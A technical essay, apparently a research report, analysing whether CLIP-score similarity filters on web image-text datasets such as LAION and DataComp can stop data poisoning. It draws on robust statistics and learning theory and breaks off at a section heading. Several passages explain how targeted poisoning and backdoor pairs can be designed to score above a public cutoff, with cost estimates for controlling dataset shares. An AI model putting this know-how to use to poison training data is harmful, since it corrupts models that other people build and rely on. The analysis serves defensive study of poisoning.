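# Can embedding-similarity data filters withstand an adversary who controls a tiny fraction of the training data?

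## How similarity filters choose training data, and what an attacker can add

Models that connect pictures with language learn from image-text pairs, each consisting of a picture from a web page and the words the page attaches to it. The largest collections hold billions of pairs, too many to check by hand, so dataset builders score every pair automatically and discard those whose text does not seem to describe the image. The score usually comes from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. A rule that keeps only the high-scoring pairs is called a similarity filter.

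Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Most poisoned pairs have to get past the filter to affect the model. But designers built these filters to catch careless captions, and a deliberate fake differs from a careless caption in ways that affect its similarity score.

### How CLIP turns a picture and a text into one number

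CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder converts a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder converts a text into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be thought of as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the networks on 400 million picture-text pairs from the internet so that the arrows for a picture and its own text would point in nearly the same direction.

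The two networks are trained to match pictures with texts. A batch of N pairs from the web gives N² possible combinations of one picture and one text, of which only N are real pairs. For each picture, the current similarities are converted into a probability for each of the N texts, and the training loss is high when the text that came with the picture gets a low probability. The same calculation runs from texts to pictures. Each step adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the N real pairs and lower that of the N² − N wrong combinations. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a single step compares about a billion combinations.

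This procedure treats any picture and text that arrived together as a "real" pair, including pairs an attacker created. It does not check whether the text accurately describes the picture.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For a picture x with embedding f(x) and a text y with embedding g(y),

s(x, y) = f(x) · g(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(y)‖).

Dividing by the lengths of the two arrows makes the score depend only on their directions. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

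In practice, most scores fall in a narrow band well below 1. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) collected 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and published their CLIP scores. Under ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, half of the pairs scored above 0.247, 10% above 0.325 and 1% above 0.384. A score of 0.3 therefore indicates a good match, not "30% similarity".

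The same cosine also lets CLIP classify pictures. A user embeds descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", then picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of cats or dogs. Many poisoning experiments test whether the model assigns a picture to a description that the attacker chose.

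### From a score to a filter

The text in a web pair is normally the alt-text, which a page supplies for readers who cannot see the image. Much of it is poor. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, in which about 11% of alt-texts were uninformative, and some were just the word "text" or "blank". Other site owners write alt-text to rank higher in search results. Dataset builders first drop very short texts and tiny images, then compute the similarity score for each remaining pair and compare it with a threshold θ.

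There are two ways to set θ. One is to fix a number in advance, as the non-profit LAION does for its open datasets. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a value they picked by looking at examples. For its successor, *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered the cutoff to 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for all others, which they scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. That step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left just under 6 billion. A recent textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), names the LAION family as the most common open substitute for OpenAI's training data, which the company never released.

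The other way is to fix the share b of pairs to keep, which then determines the cutoff θ. Gadre and colleagues tried many shares and got the best models from roughly the top 30%, or 3.8 billion of their 12.8 billion pairs. Keeping that share requires a cutoff of 0.281 with ViT-B/32, almost exactly LAION's cutoff for English, but 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14, so a threshold can't be interpreted without knowing which model produced the scores. Many pairs score close to the cutoff, so small changes to it also matter a good deal. Under ViT-B/32, raising it from 0.281 to 0.300 reduces the share kept from 30% to 20%.

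Four invented pairs show how the rules work. The attacker wants a model to identify the lighthouse in one particular photograph as a windmill, and to answer "windmill" whenever a picture contains a small printed mark.

| Pair | Score | Fixed cutoff, θ = 0.28 | Top half | Top three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Honest: a harbour, "fishing boats in the harbour at dusk" | 0.34 | kept | kept | kept |
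| B. Honest but careless: a bicycle, "summer trip, day three" | 0.22 | removed | removed | kept |
| C. Mismatched poisoned pair: the lighthouse, "an old windmill in a field" | 0.17 | removed | removed | removed |
| D. Matching poisoned pair: a real windmill with the printed mark in a corner, "a windmill in a field" | 0.31 | kept | kept | kept |

All three rules remove pair C, whose text plainly does not fit, and keep pair D, whose text fits. Scoring pair D by itself cannot reveal a problem, because any harm it does comes from the printed mark it shares with other pairs the same attacker planted.

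Under a top-share rule, unlike a fixed cutoff, whether a pair is kept depends on the scores of the other pairs. Suppose an honest pair with a score of 0.20 replaced D. The fixed cutoff would then keep only A, while the top-half rule would keep A and B, so under the top-half rule D had pushed out B, an honest pair. A mismatched pair can also pass a top-share rule if the rest of the pool scores low enough. In a pool of billions, this dependence hardly matters to an attacker who supplies one pair in ten thousand, because those pairs can shift the cutoff by at most one ten-thousandth of the ranking. The attacker therefore faces an effectively fixed cutoff under either rule. LAION published its cutoff, and anyone can estimate a top-share cutoff from the scores that Gadre and colleagues released.

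Neither group chose its threshold with an attacker in mind. LAION's builders judged by eye whether texts fitted their images, and Gadre and colleagues went by the accuracy of the resulting models, which does improve with filtering. The theory of these filters also leaves out attackers. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, model web data as a mixture in which the image and text express the same concept with probability η and otherwise express independently drawn concepts. They chose random corruption over the adversarial kind studied in robust statistics because they think it describes ordinary web noise better, and it probably does. But a randomly drawn caption tends to score low because nobody chose it to match the image, while an attacker can choose both the image and the caption to get a high score.

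### What the attacker controls and knows

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do, knows and wants. The attacker here has only the ability to insert or modify some of the training examples, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls "training data control" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker can put pictures and captions on web pages that a crawler will visit, or change existing pages, but cannot touch the training code, the finished model or anyone else's data. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assume the same limits in *TraceGuard* and let the attacker optimise each poisoned pair individually.

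An attacker sometimes controls only part of a picture-caption pair. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis) assumes an attacker who writes both the picture and the caption. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who buys expired web domains to which a published dataset still points. This attacker can replace the pictures but not the captions, which are stored in the dataset. The replacement also happens after filtering, so the score that admitted the pair was computed on the original picture.

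NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system, from black-box (almost nothing) to white-box (everything). An attack on a filter that uses a public CLIP model falls between the two. The attacker may know little about the model that will be trained on the data, but can download the scoring model and, before publishing a pair, compute the score the filter will give it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called adaptive, and this seems a fair assumption for a filter with public weights and a published cutoff. The defender knows much less, and in the setting of Li and colleagues cannot tell whether the data contain any poison, how much there is, or what it is meant to do.

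Attackers differ in what they are after:

- **General damage.** NIST calls this availability poisoning: the model gets worse at everything. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal it, and the simple version, which just attaches wrong labels, may need a large percentage of the data.
- **A targeted attack.** The model should give a wrong answer, of the attacker's choosing, on one or a few particular inputs. For a picture x′ and a false label y′, the attacker succeeds if the trained model assigns y′ to x′. Everything else should work as before, so accuracy tests have little to find.
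- **A backdoor.** The model should give the attacker's answer for any picture that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner. This takes access at two moments, since the attacker must plant the trigger in training pairs and later put it on the pictures that the finished model receives.

The realistic aims for an attacker who controls a tiny share of the data are targeted attacks and backdoors, since these require only one local change in a model that otherwise learns normally from everyone else's pairs.

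### How to measure an attack and a filter

The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of the data that the attacker controls. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, 0.01% is 300 pairs and 0.0001% is three. In a dataset of 1 billion pairs, the same fractions are 100,000 and 1,000. The smaller dataset is about the size of Conceptual Captions, which Carlini and Terzis used in their experiments, and the larger is closer to what builders of open models now use. Controlling this much data can be inexpensive. For example, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M's images, or about 40,000 images.

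The value of ε also depends on whether it is measured before or after filtering. If 1,000 poisoned pairs are among a billion candidates and all of them survive a filter that keeps 30%, they end up among 300 million pairs, so filtering alone more than triples their share.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. For a targeted attack on a single picture, each trained model yields only one test case, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted those that gave the false label. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a random guess among the thousand possible labels. For a backdoor, the test cases are pictures with the trigger, and one model can supply thousands. A success rate measured after filtering should be compared with the rate without filtering.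 One of the attacks that Li and colleagues tested succeeded in only 0.02% of cases before any defence, so a low rate afterwards would not be evidence that the defence worked.

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned pairs it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of clean pairs it removes. If a poisoned pair survives with probability S_p and a clean pair with probability S_c, recall is 1 − S_p and the false positive rate is 1 − S_c. A pair is "clean" here if no attacker made it, so the pair with the careless bicycle caption counts as clean.

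A quality filter that keeps the top 30% of a pool discards about 70% of the clean pairs, so a recall of 70% is no better than discarding pairs at random. In the four-pair example, the cutoff at 0.28 removes one of two poisoned pairs and one of two clean ones, which leaves the poisoned share unchanged. Recall is better reported separately for mismatched and matching poisoned pairs, because the average doesn't show that the rule caught the mismatched pair and missed the matching one. Figures from different studies may also describe very different rules. The similarity filter that Li and colleagues test as a baseline removes about 5% of the clean pairs on average, far less than LAION's 90%.

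High recall can also mislead because the model still trains on the poisoned pairs the filter misses. A filter that catches 99% of 300 poisoned pairs leaves three. With three pairs, Carlini and Terzis succeeded fairly often against a single picture, but three left over from a backdoor attack might have no effect.

An attack works only if the poisoned pairs pass the filter and still affect the model as the attacker intended. A pair that passes may no longer do so, because rewriting it until its text fits its picture may also remove the false association that made it useful to the attacker. A study that measures only detection doesn't show what the surviving pairs would do to a model. Training on poisoned data without a filter shows what such pairs can do, but not whether they would have passed one.

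## What contamination models and breakdown points guarantee

Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied how far a few bad values can distort a result. Their field, robust statistics, provides limits that hold even if an attacker chooses those values. A dataset builder who cannot predict the next attack would want such a guarantee, but most existing ones cover quantities computed from the whole dataset, such as an average, which a targeted attack hardly changes. Newer results in learning theory cover attacks on a single answer and are much less reassuring.

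### Two models of bad data

In 1964 Peter Huber proposed treating contaminated data as a mixture. Each data point comes from the distribution of interest, P, with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution, Q, with probability ε, so the data as a whole follow

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

The contaminating distribution Q can be anything, including whatever does the most damage, but the adversary in this model can only add points and must choose Q without seeing the good ones. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) use a stronger model, which they call strong contamination, where the adversary inspects all n data points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points.

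An attacker who publishes new web pages adds points, as in Huber's model, but can look at other public pages first. An attacker who buys an expired domain replaces pictures, but only those the domain hosted. A guarantee against strong contamination covers both attacks. It may be too pessimistic, though, because a strong adversary could delete every honest picture of some rare object, which hardly anyone can do on the web.

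### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968 for infinitely large samples, and David Donoho and Huber gave this version for finite datasets in 1983.

Suppose a dataset contains the values 1, 2, 3, …, 1,000, and an adversary replaces the 1 with 1,000,000. The trimmed mean in the table drops the ten lowest and ten highest values and averages the rest.

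| Estimate | Clean data | One value corrupted | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 500.5 | 1,500.5 | 1 value (0.1%) |
| Trimmed mean | 500.5 | 501.5 | 11 values (1.1%) |
| Median | 500.5 | 501.5 | 500 values (50%) |

One bad value can shift the mean by any amount. A trimmed mean that drops the ten largest and ten smallest values can withstand ten huge bad values, but an eleventh can shift it by any amount too. The median stays bounded until half of the values are bad. Trimming is a simple filter that ranks the data, discards both ends and keeps the rest. Its guarantee depends on harmful values being extreme.

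"Arbitrarily far" is a poor standard for a quantity with a limited range. A cosine cannot leave the interval from −1 to 1, so by the classical definition the average similarity score of a dataset never breaks down. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, put a stated error δ in the place of infinity. Write θ̂(Y) for the estimate from the clean part of the sample and θ̂(X) for the estimate from all of it. The δ-breakdown point is the smallest ε at which, for some true parameter and some Q,

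Pr[ L(θ̂(Y), θ̂(X)) > δ ] > c,

where L measures how far apart the two estimates are and c is a small fixed probability.

Replacing one score changes its value by at most 2, so an attacker who replaces a share ε of the scores can move their average by at most 2ε. Moving the average by 0.01 therefore requires at least 0.5% of the data, and an attacker who controls 0.01% can move it by at most 0.0002.

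Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, apply the same idea to the dataset in hand. They ask what share of the observed values would have to change to shift a statistic by a chosen amount. In the example above, shifting the mean by 10 requires changing one value, and shifting the median by 10 requires changing ten. They also work out how many changed values would reverse the result of a statistical test. This is closer to a targeted attack, in which the adversary wants to flip one particular conclusion. Their formulas cover estimators and tests for one-dimensional data, with blood-pressure readings as the worked application. The statistic could also be a model's answer for a particular photograph, but the formulas give no way to compute the required number of changes for a trained network.

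### The error that remains below breakdown

When the adversary's share of the data is below the breakdown point, an estimate's error is bounded, but some error remains no matter how much data one collects. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why with two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions whose means differ by about ε. The two overlap so heavily that an adversary who controls a share ε of the data can make them look the same by adding points to each where the other is denser. No method can then tell which mean is the true one.

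The unavoidable error is therefore on the order of ε standard deviations. It rises to order √ε if we know only a limit on the good data's variance. If ε is one in ten thousand, these errors are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

The estimate also has ordinary sampling error, which is of order √(d/n) for n points of d numbers each. Chen and colleagues show that contamination does not worsen the best achievable rate until there are about √(nd) bad points. For a billion embeddings of 512 numbers each, that threshold is about 716,000. An attacker who supplies one pair in ten thousand controls 100,000, so if embeddings followed a Gaussian distribution, this attacker could not noticeably worsen the best estimate of the average embedding. This guarantee is strong but of little use here, because an attacker who wants a lighthouse called a windmill is not trying to shift the average embedding.

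### Why distance fails in high dimensions

Tukey's median, the estimator that achieves this best rate, is a point that is central from every direction, but it is infeasible to compute beyond a few dimensions. The practical alternative again seems to be trimming, which discards points that lie far from the centre.

With many dimensions, a harmful point no longer has to lie unusually far from the centre. Suppose each point has d independent coordinates with standard deviation 1. Its squared distance from the centre is a sum of d terms that average 1, so nearly all good points lie at a distance of about √d, or 22.6 when d = 512. An adversary can put every bad point at that distance, all in one direction. A distance rule cannot remove them without also removing most of the good points, and together they shift the mean by ε√d. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic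 Statistics*, notes that other simple remedies, such as taking the median of each coordinate, also have an error that grows with the dimension. Until 2016, every known method either had this defect or needed computing time that grew exponentially with d.

The way out was to judge the points by their joint effect. If a share ε of bad points moves the mean by an amount δ in some direction, those points must lie, on average, at least δ/ε from the centre along it. They then add at least

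ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. The variance ought to be 1, so the group shows up as excess spread even though none of its members looks odd. The algorithm that Diakonikolas and Kane call filtering uses this as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which records the spread of the data in every direction.
2. Find the direction of greatest spread. If the variance there is hardly above 1, stop and return the mean.
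3. Otherwise look at the data along that direction only, find a cutoff beyond which there are clearly more points than a Gaussian would put there, and remove those points.
4. Start again with what is left.

The procedure also removes some good points, but it removes more bad ones. For Gaussian data, the final error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)) plus the sampling error, and the contamination term does not grow with the dimension.

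The advantage shrinks as the attacker's share shrinks. The figures below are for 512 dimensions, with all the bad points in one spot at distance 22.6.

| Share of bad points | Shift of the mean | Variance in their direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 6.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.0023 | 1.05 |
| 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 1.0005 |

Even with a billion points, the measured variance fluctuates by chance by roughly √(d/n), about 0.0007. The 1% group is obvious and the 0.01% group is still detectable, but the 0.0001% group can't be distinguished from chance variation. Real embeddings are harder than this because they cluster by subject, so a high-variance direction may just separate cars from food.

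Diakonikolas and Kane state that their method only has to find the "consequential outliers", the bad points that can significantly move the estimate, rather than every bad point. This is sensible when the goal is to protect the estimate. But a handful of poisoned pairs about one lighthouse has no visible effect on the mean, so the algorithm can leave them all in the data and still meet its guarantee.

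### Filtering for a model that someone else will train

So far the person who removes the bad points also computes the result. Dataset builders usually publish the cleaned data, and other people train whatever they like on them. Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, study this arrangement, which they call learner-agnostic robust prefiltering. A filter F turns the dataset S into a subset F(S), and they judge it by the worst result among a given set of learning methods:

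R(F) = max over learners l of the loss of l after training on F(S).

They first show that, for some sets of learners, no filter can keep every learner's error low. In one example, a suitable filter lets the best learner reach an error of order ε², but the worst learner's error stays above a fixed constant under every possible filter.

Their positive result concerns estimating a single number after a filter has cut off both tails of the data. The downstream learners are estimators with one setting, k, and range from the median (k near 0) to the mean (k very large). The bound on the squared error has one part that grows with ε and another that grows with the largest k² in the set, so the least robust learner limits the guarantee.

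Another of their calculations carries over to any filter. Suppose a filter removes a share p of the data, and a share t of what it removes is bad. The contamination afterwards is

(ε − tp) / (1 − p),

which is lower than ε only if t is higher than ε, or in other words if the filter's recall exceeds its false positive rate.

Minchev and colleagues tested filters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, after adding 30% random label noise. A small network scored each example by how badly it fitted, and the filter dropped the worst quarter, much as a top-share similarity filter drops the lowest scores. It caught more than 75% of the bad examples, which reduces the contamination from 30% to 10% or less. The eight networks they trained had accuracies between 52% and 62.5%, which rose to 67% when each had a filter tuned for it. Using one filter for all eight raised the error rate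 by a relative 2% or so on average.

These are good results for careless labeling. But the noise was random and thousands of times more common than the poison considered here, and the results measure average accuracy. The definition takes the maximum over learners, while a targeted attacker picks the worst input.

### Five clean examples in a billion

Suppose a dataset of a billion pairs contains five that name a certain lighthouse correctly, and an attacker adds ten that name it incorrectly. The contamination fraction is one in a hundred million, and the average similarity score can change by at most 0.00000002. But two thirds of the pairs about this lighthouse are now poisoned.

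If a subject has *m* clean pairs and *a* poisoned ones, the local poisoned share is *a*/(*a* + *m*). When there are five clean pairs, six poisoned ones are enough to make most of the evidence about the subject false. An attacker who controls one pair in a million has a thousand pairs in a dataset of a billion. A quality filter may increase the poisoned share, because one that keeps 30% of clean pairs would leave only one or two of the five on average.

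Besides the five pairs, the model is also trained on examples of many other lighthouses, as well as windmills, and these counteract the false name. The effect of the local share depends on how much the model relies on local evidence.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks (2020)* considers the extreme case of a completely local learner, which decides about each subgroup of the data using only that subgroup's examples. If n examples come from a mixture of k subgroups, an attack of at most n/k examples can change the learner's result with probability above one half. The more varied the data, the larger k is and the fewer examples the attack needs. *Fragile Giants (2024)* hypothesises that larger models come closer to this extreme because they memorise more. That would be a concern for models trained on billions of pairs, but the theorem covers only completely local learners.

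### Learning theory for attacks on a single answer

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, remark that it is unclear how to define a targeted attack on a parameter such as a mean, so studying targeted attacks requires a theory of predictions. In the version they study, the attacker sees the training examples and the test example (x, y) that the learner will be tested on, and may then change a limited number of training examples.

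Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, measure the damage by the probability, over a random training set S of n examples and a random test example (x, y), that

some S′ differs from S in at most εn examples, and the learner trained on S′ gets x wrong.

The attacker may choose a different S′ for every x. The learner does not know x in advance, so it has to guard essentially every x at once, as *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks (2022)* stresses.

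Whether a learner can withstand poisoning depends first on how the number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset. Gao and colleagues prove that if it grows more slowly than the dataset, anything learnable without an attacker remains learnable with one. Their proof builds on a voting scheme by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, which splits the data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes the majority answer. Each added example lands in one part and can change only one vote, so the learner can certify that an answer is safe if it leads by more than twice as many votes as there are added examples. If the poison grows in proportion to the data, as it does when an attacker controls a fixed share of the web, the attacker can push the error towards 100% in some problems.

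Hanneke and colleagues then found the best achievable error under attack for a fixed ε. It depends on how flexible the classifiers under consideration are, as measured by the VC dimension, V, which is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. If at least one of these classifiers makes no mistakes on clean data, the best achievable error is of order V · ε.

For data that no classifier fits perfectly, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error beyond the unavoidable part is of order √(Vε), up to logarithmic factors. Achieving this requires a randomized learner, because in some problems an attacker can raise any deterministic learner's error to at least twice the unavoidable error, which is close to 100% when the labels are nearly coin tosses.

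Chornomaz and colleagues explain where V comes from with a game of coins. There are V coins, each with its own unknown bias, and n recorded tosses spread evenly over them. The learner has to predict a new toss of one coin. An attacker who knows which coin it will be can make all εn changes to that coin's n/V tosses, corrupting a share Vε of them. With a thousand coins and ε at one in ten thousand, the attacker corrupts 10% of that coin's tosses. Ignoring constants, the error is then on the order of 0.1 for data that some classifier fits perfectly and 0.3 for noisy data.

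In their proof, Chornomaz and colleagues draw each coin's bias independently, so a learner cannot guess one bias from the others. Pictures on the web are not independent in this way, so what a real model knows about other lighthouses does help with this one.

The general bound is also too loose to show whether a large network is vulnerable. With hundreds of millions of adjustable weights, the VC dimension is typically so high that Vε exceeds 1 even at one poisoned example in a million. The formula then guarantees no protection, but it does not prove that a given attack will work either. Gao and colleagues tested four kinds of classifier on real data and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Two standard remedies for overfitting did not help. The researchers suggest memorisation as a possible reason, which fits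 the argument of *Fragile Giants*.

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit that is easier to apply because it deals with one input at a time. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean random examples to get a certain input right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The intuition is that with more poison than this, any random sample large enough to learn from will probably contain some. Wang and colleagues prove the rule for several simplified problems, including one where every input has an unrelated label and the learner can only memorise.

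The lighthouse has five clean pairs in a billion, so a random sample needs about 200 million pairs to include one. If the model can learn the name only from those pairs, N/n is about five. If related pictures let it get the answer right after 10,000 random pairs, N/n rises to 100,000, or one pair in ten thousand. An attacker who controls a share ε of the data threatens answers that take more than roughly 1/ε random examples to learn. When ε is one in a million, these answers depend on things that appear less than about once in a million pairs. A web dataset contains many such things, including private individuals, small companies and particular buildings.

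The adversary in the conjecture can remove clean examples as well as add poisoned ones, so an adversary who can only add examples may need more than N/n. This count includes only the poisoned examples that reach training. Filtering the data before training improves the odds for a given answer if it removes a larger share of the poisoned examples than of the clean examples from which the model would learn that answer.

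## What a score threshold can and cannot exclude

An attacker who controls one pair in ten thousand can hardly move a similarity filter's cutoff, even if the filter keeps a fixed share of the pairs, ranked by score. But the attacker can submit pairs that score above the cutoff, and the theory offers much less protection against that.

### How far an attacker can move the cutoff

The pairs that survive a top-share filter are either poisoned or clean, so the share b that the filter keeps satisfies

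b = εS_p + (1 − ε)S_c,

where S_p and S_c are the survival probabilities of poisoned and clean pairs. Solving for the clean survival probability gives

S_c = (b − εS_p) / (1 − ε).

The attacker influences S_c only through S_p, which lies between 0 and 1. With b = 0.3 and ε = 0.0001, S_c is 0.30003 if every poisoned pair fails the filter and 0.29993 if every one passes. In the DataComp pool, going from the top 30% to the top 20% raises the ViT-B/32 cutoff by 0.019, so a change this small would move the cutoff by roughly 0.00001.

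The cutoff breaks down only when the attacker controls a large part of the pool. If the filter keeps the top 30% of pairs, an attacker who controls 30% of the pool could fill every place and leave no room for clean data. For a filter that keeps 10%, controlling 10% of the pool would be enough.

### Everything the filter accepts is available to the attacker

Some outlier rules are easier to distort. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained classifiers to separate two classes, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, after a filter had removed outliers. The filter dropped points that were too far from their class's centroid, the average of all points with that label. It also dropped points that were too far from that centroid along the line joining the two centroids.

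The researchers call the set of points that a filter accepts the feasible set, F. The defender trains only on points in F, while the attacker knows the rule and may use any point in F. For a similarity filter,

F = {(x, y) : s(x, y) > θ}.

Whether the filter protects the model then depends on how much harm an attacker can do with points inside F. Steinhardt and colleagues compared an ideal filter, which used the true centroids, with a realistic one, which used centroids computed from the poisoned data. The table gives the number of poisoned points as a percentage of the number of clean points.

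| Dataset | Poison added | Error without poison | Error, true centroids | Error, poisoned centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB reviews, positive or negative | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

Against the realistic filter, the attack on the digits dataset put nearly all its points in one place. This shifted the centroid and turned the line between the two centroids until the filter accepted points that the ideal filter would have rejected. The attack needed a lot of poison, and the image datasets were still safe with 5% or less.

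A similarity filter with a ready-made scoring model doesn't have this weakness. The attacker's pairs do not change the model that scores them, and under a top-share rule they affect only the cutoff, which hardly moves. (A scoring model that was itself trained on poisoned data is another matter.)

The IMDB result is more worrying for similarity filters, because the attacker could not influence the filter and still nearly doubled the error with 3% poison. Each review was represented by which of 89,527 words it contained. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the set of points that pass the filter without moving the two classes further apart. Image-text pairs also vary in many ways that barely affect their similarity score.

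The same paper gives a bound on the harm. For any model w, the average training loss under the worst attack is at most

(average loss of w on clean data) + ε · (highest loss of w on any point in F).

To find a good w, the algorithm repeatedly finds the accepted point that the current model fits worst, adds it to the attack, and adjusts the model to fit it better. These points form an actual attack, which on the image data did almost as much harm as the bound allows.

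If ε, the poisoned fraction of the training data, is 0.0001 and no accepted point has a loss above 10, poisoning can add at most 0.001 to the average loss. This is good protection against general damage, but it does not rule out a targeted attack. Getting one test picture in a million wrong, with a loss of 10, raises a model's average loss by only 0.00001, a hundredth of the bound. The bound also requires a convex loss, so it does not apply to neural networks such as CLIP.

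Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied an attacker who tries to produce a particular model rather than a high average loss. The attacker targets a logistic regression learner that updates on one example at a time, and the defender may build the filter from clean data that the attacker cannot alter. Each accepted example moves the model in a direction that depends on the example, so the shape of the set of examples the filter accepts determines where the attacker can steer the model.

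A simple attack provably succeeds quickly if the filter accepts examples that push the current model straight towards the attacker's, with pushes of every small size. The number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. If the accepted pushes all lie inside a convex region that contains nothing in that direction, no number of examples will produce the attacker's model, because combining pushes from a convex region never gives a direction outside it. Between these two cases, an attack can be anything from quick to impossible.

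A similarity filter blocks some poisoned pairs. It rejects a picture of the lighthouse captioned only "windmill", so the attacker cannot teach that association in isolation. But the attacker can look for accepted pairs that teach the false association along with something true.

### Why filtering works against random mismatch

The most detailed theory of similarity filtering is the one by Pareek and colleagues, who assume that mismatched pairs arise by chance. They represent a picture x and its text x̃ as

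x = Uz + noise, x̃ = Ũz̃ + noise.

The vectors z and z̃ each contain r numbers, one per concept. The matrix U maps concepts to picture features, and Ũ maps them to text features. A fraction η of the n pairs is clean, meaning z and z̃ are identical, and the rest are corrupted pairs where z and z̃ are independent.

The encoders in this theory are linear, and the similarity score is a plain inner product instead of a cosine. These simplifications allow an exact solution. Training amounts to building the table

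S = (1/n) Σ x_i x̃_iᵀ,

which records how strongly each picture feature occurs together with each text feature, and keeping the r strongest associations in it. (The mathematical tool for this is the singular value decomposition.) The error measures the angle between the concepts the encoders have learned and the true ones.

Corrupted pairs contribute nothing to the table on average, since their pictures and texts are unrelated. The true associations therefore appear with strength η, among random fluctuations of order 1/√n. Dividing the fluctuations by the strength gives an error of order 1/(η√n), and Pareek and colleagues prove that without filtering the error cannot be of lower order.

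Their filter works in three steps:

1. Train a first model, the teacher, on half of the pairs.
2. Score the other half with the teacher and keep the pairs above a threshold.
3. Train a new model on the pairs that remain.

With a well-chosen threshold, the error falls to order 1/√(ηn), the same rate as with a perfect filter that kept exactly the ηn clean pairs. If a quarter of the data is clean, the error drops from 4/√n to 2/√n, ignoring constants. Without a filter, halving the error would take four times as much data.

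A score threshold can remove most corrupted pairs because they tend to score lower than clean ones. If the scoring model knows the true concepts, corrupted pairs score 0 on average and clean pairs score r, the number of concepts. With 16 concepts and almost no noise, the corrupted scores have a standard deviation of 4, and the clean scores average 16 with a standard deviation of about 5.7. A threshold of 8 then keeps about 95% of the clean pairs and only 2% or 3% of the corrupted ones.

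When clean data are very scarce, with η below about 1/r², the filter's error no longer depends on η, so filtering beats the perfect filter's rate. This is possible because some corrupted pairs are useful. A picture and a text drawn independently sometimes agree by chance, and the filter keeps the pairs that do. Averaged over many such pairs, their partial agreement reinforces the true associations.

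Pareek and colleagues confirmed both patterns on 10 million synthetic pairs. They also cite an earlier experiment with real image-text data, where accuracy fell more slowly with filtering than without it as the share of clean data shrank.

### Where the proof relies on chance

Much of Pareek and colleagues' proof would still hold with an attacker. The exact solution applies to any data, and so does the inequality that bounds the error in the learned concepts in terms of the disturbance to the table. The proof fails at the step showing that the corrupted pairs that pass the filter average out to a multiple of the true associations.

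This step uses a symmetry. Suppose a retained pair has a positive amount of "lighthouse" in its picture and of "windmill" in its text. Reversing the sign of "lighthouse" in both the picture and the text leaves the score unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel in the product. Under the random model, the reversed pair is exactly as likely as the original, but it links "lighthouse" to "windmill" with the opposite sign. Over many random pairs, such false associations therefore cancel, and only the true ones are left.

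An attacker submits the pairs that link "lighthouse" to "windmill" and leaves out the ones that would cancel them. The false association remains in the table after filtering, and more data will not average it out.

The proof also assumes that all pairs are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the teacher's errors come only from chance. An attacker could violate the first assumption by coordinating the pairs, and the second by poisoning the teacher's half of the data.

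Even so, a tiny amount of poison would do little damage within this model. All r concepts are equally common, so each true association appears in the table with a strength of at least about η. An attacker who controls one pair in ten thousand and is restricted to embeddings of length 1 can add at most 0.0001 to any entry. The model leaves out the many rare subjects on the real web.

### A poisoned pair that passes

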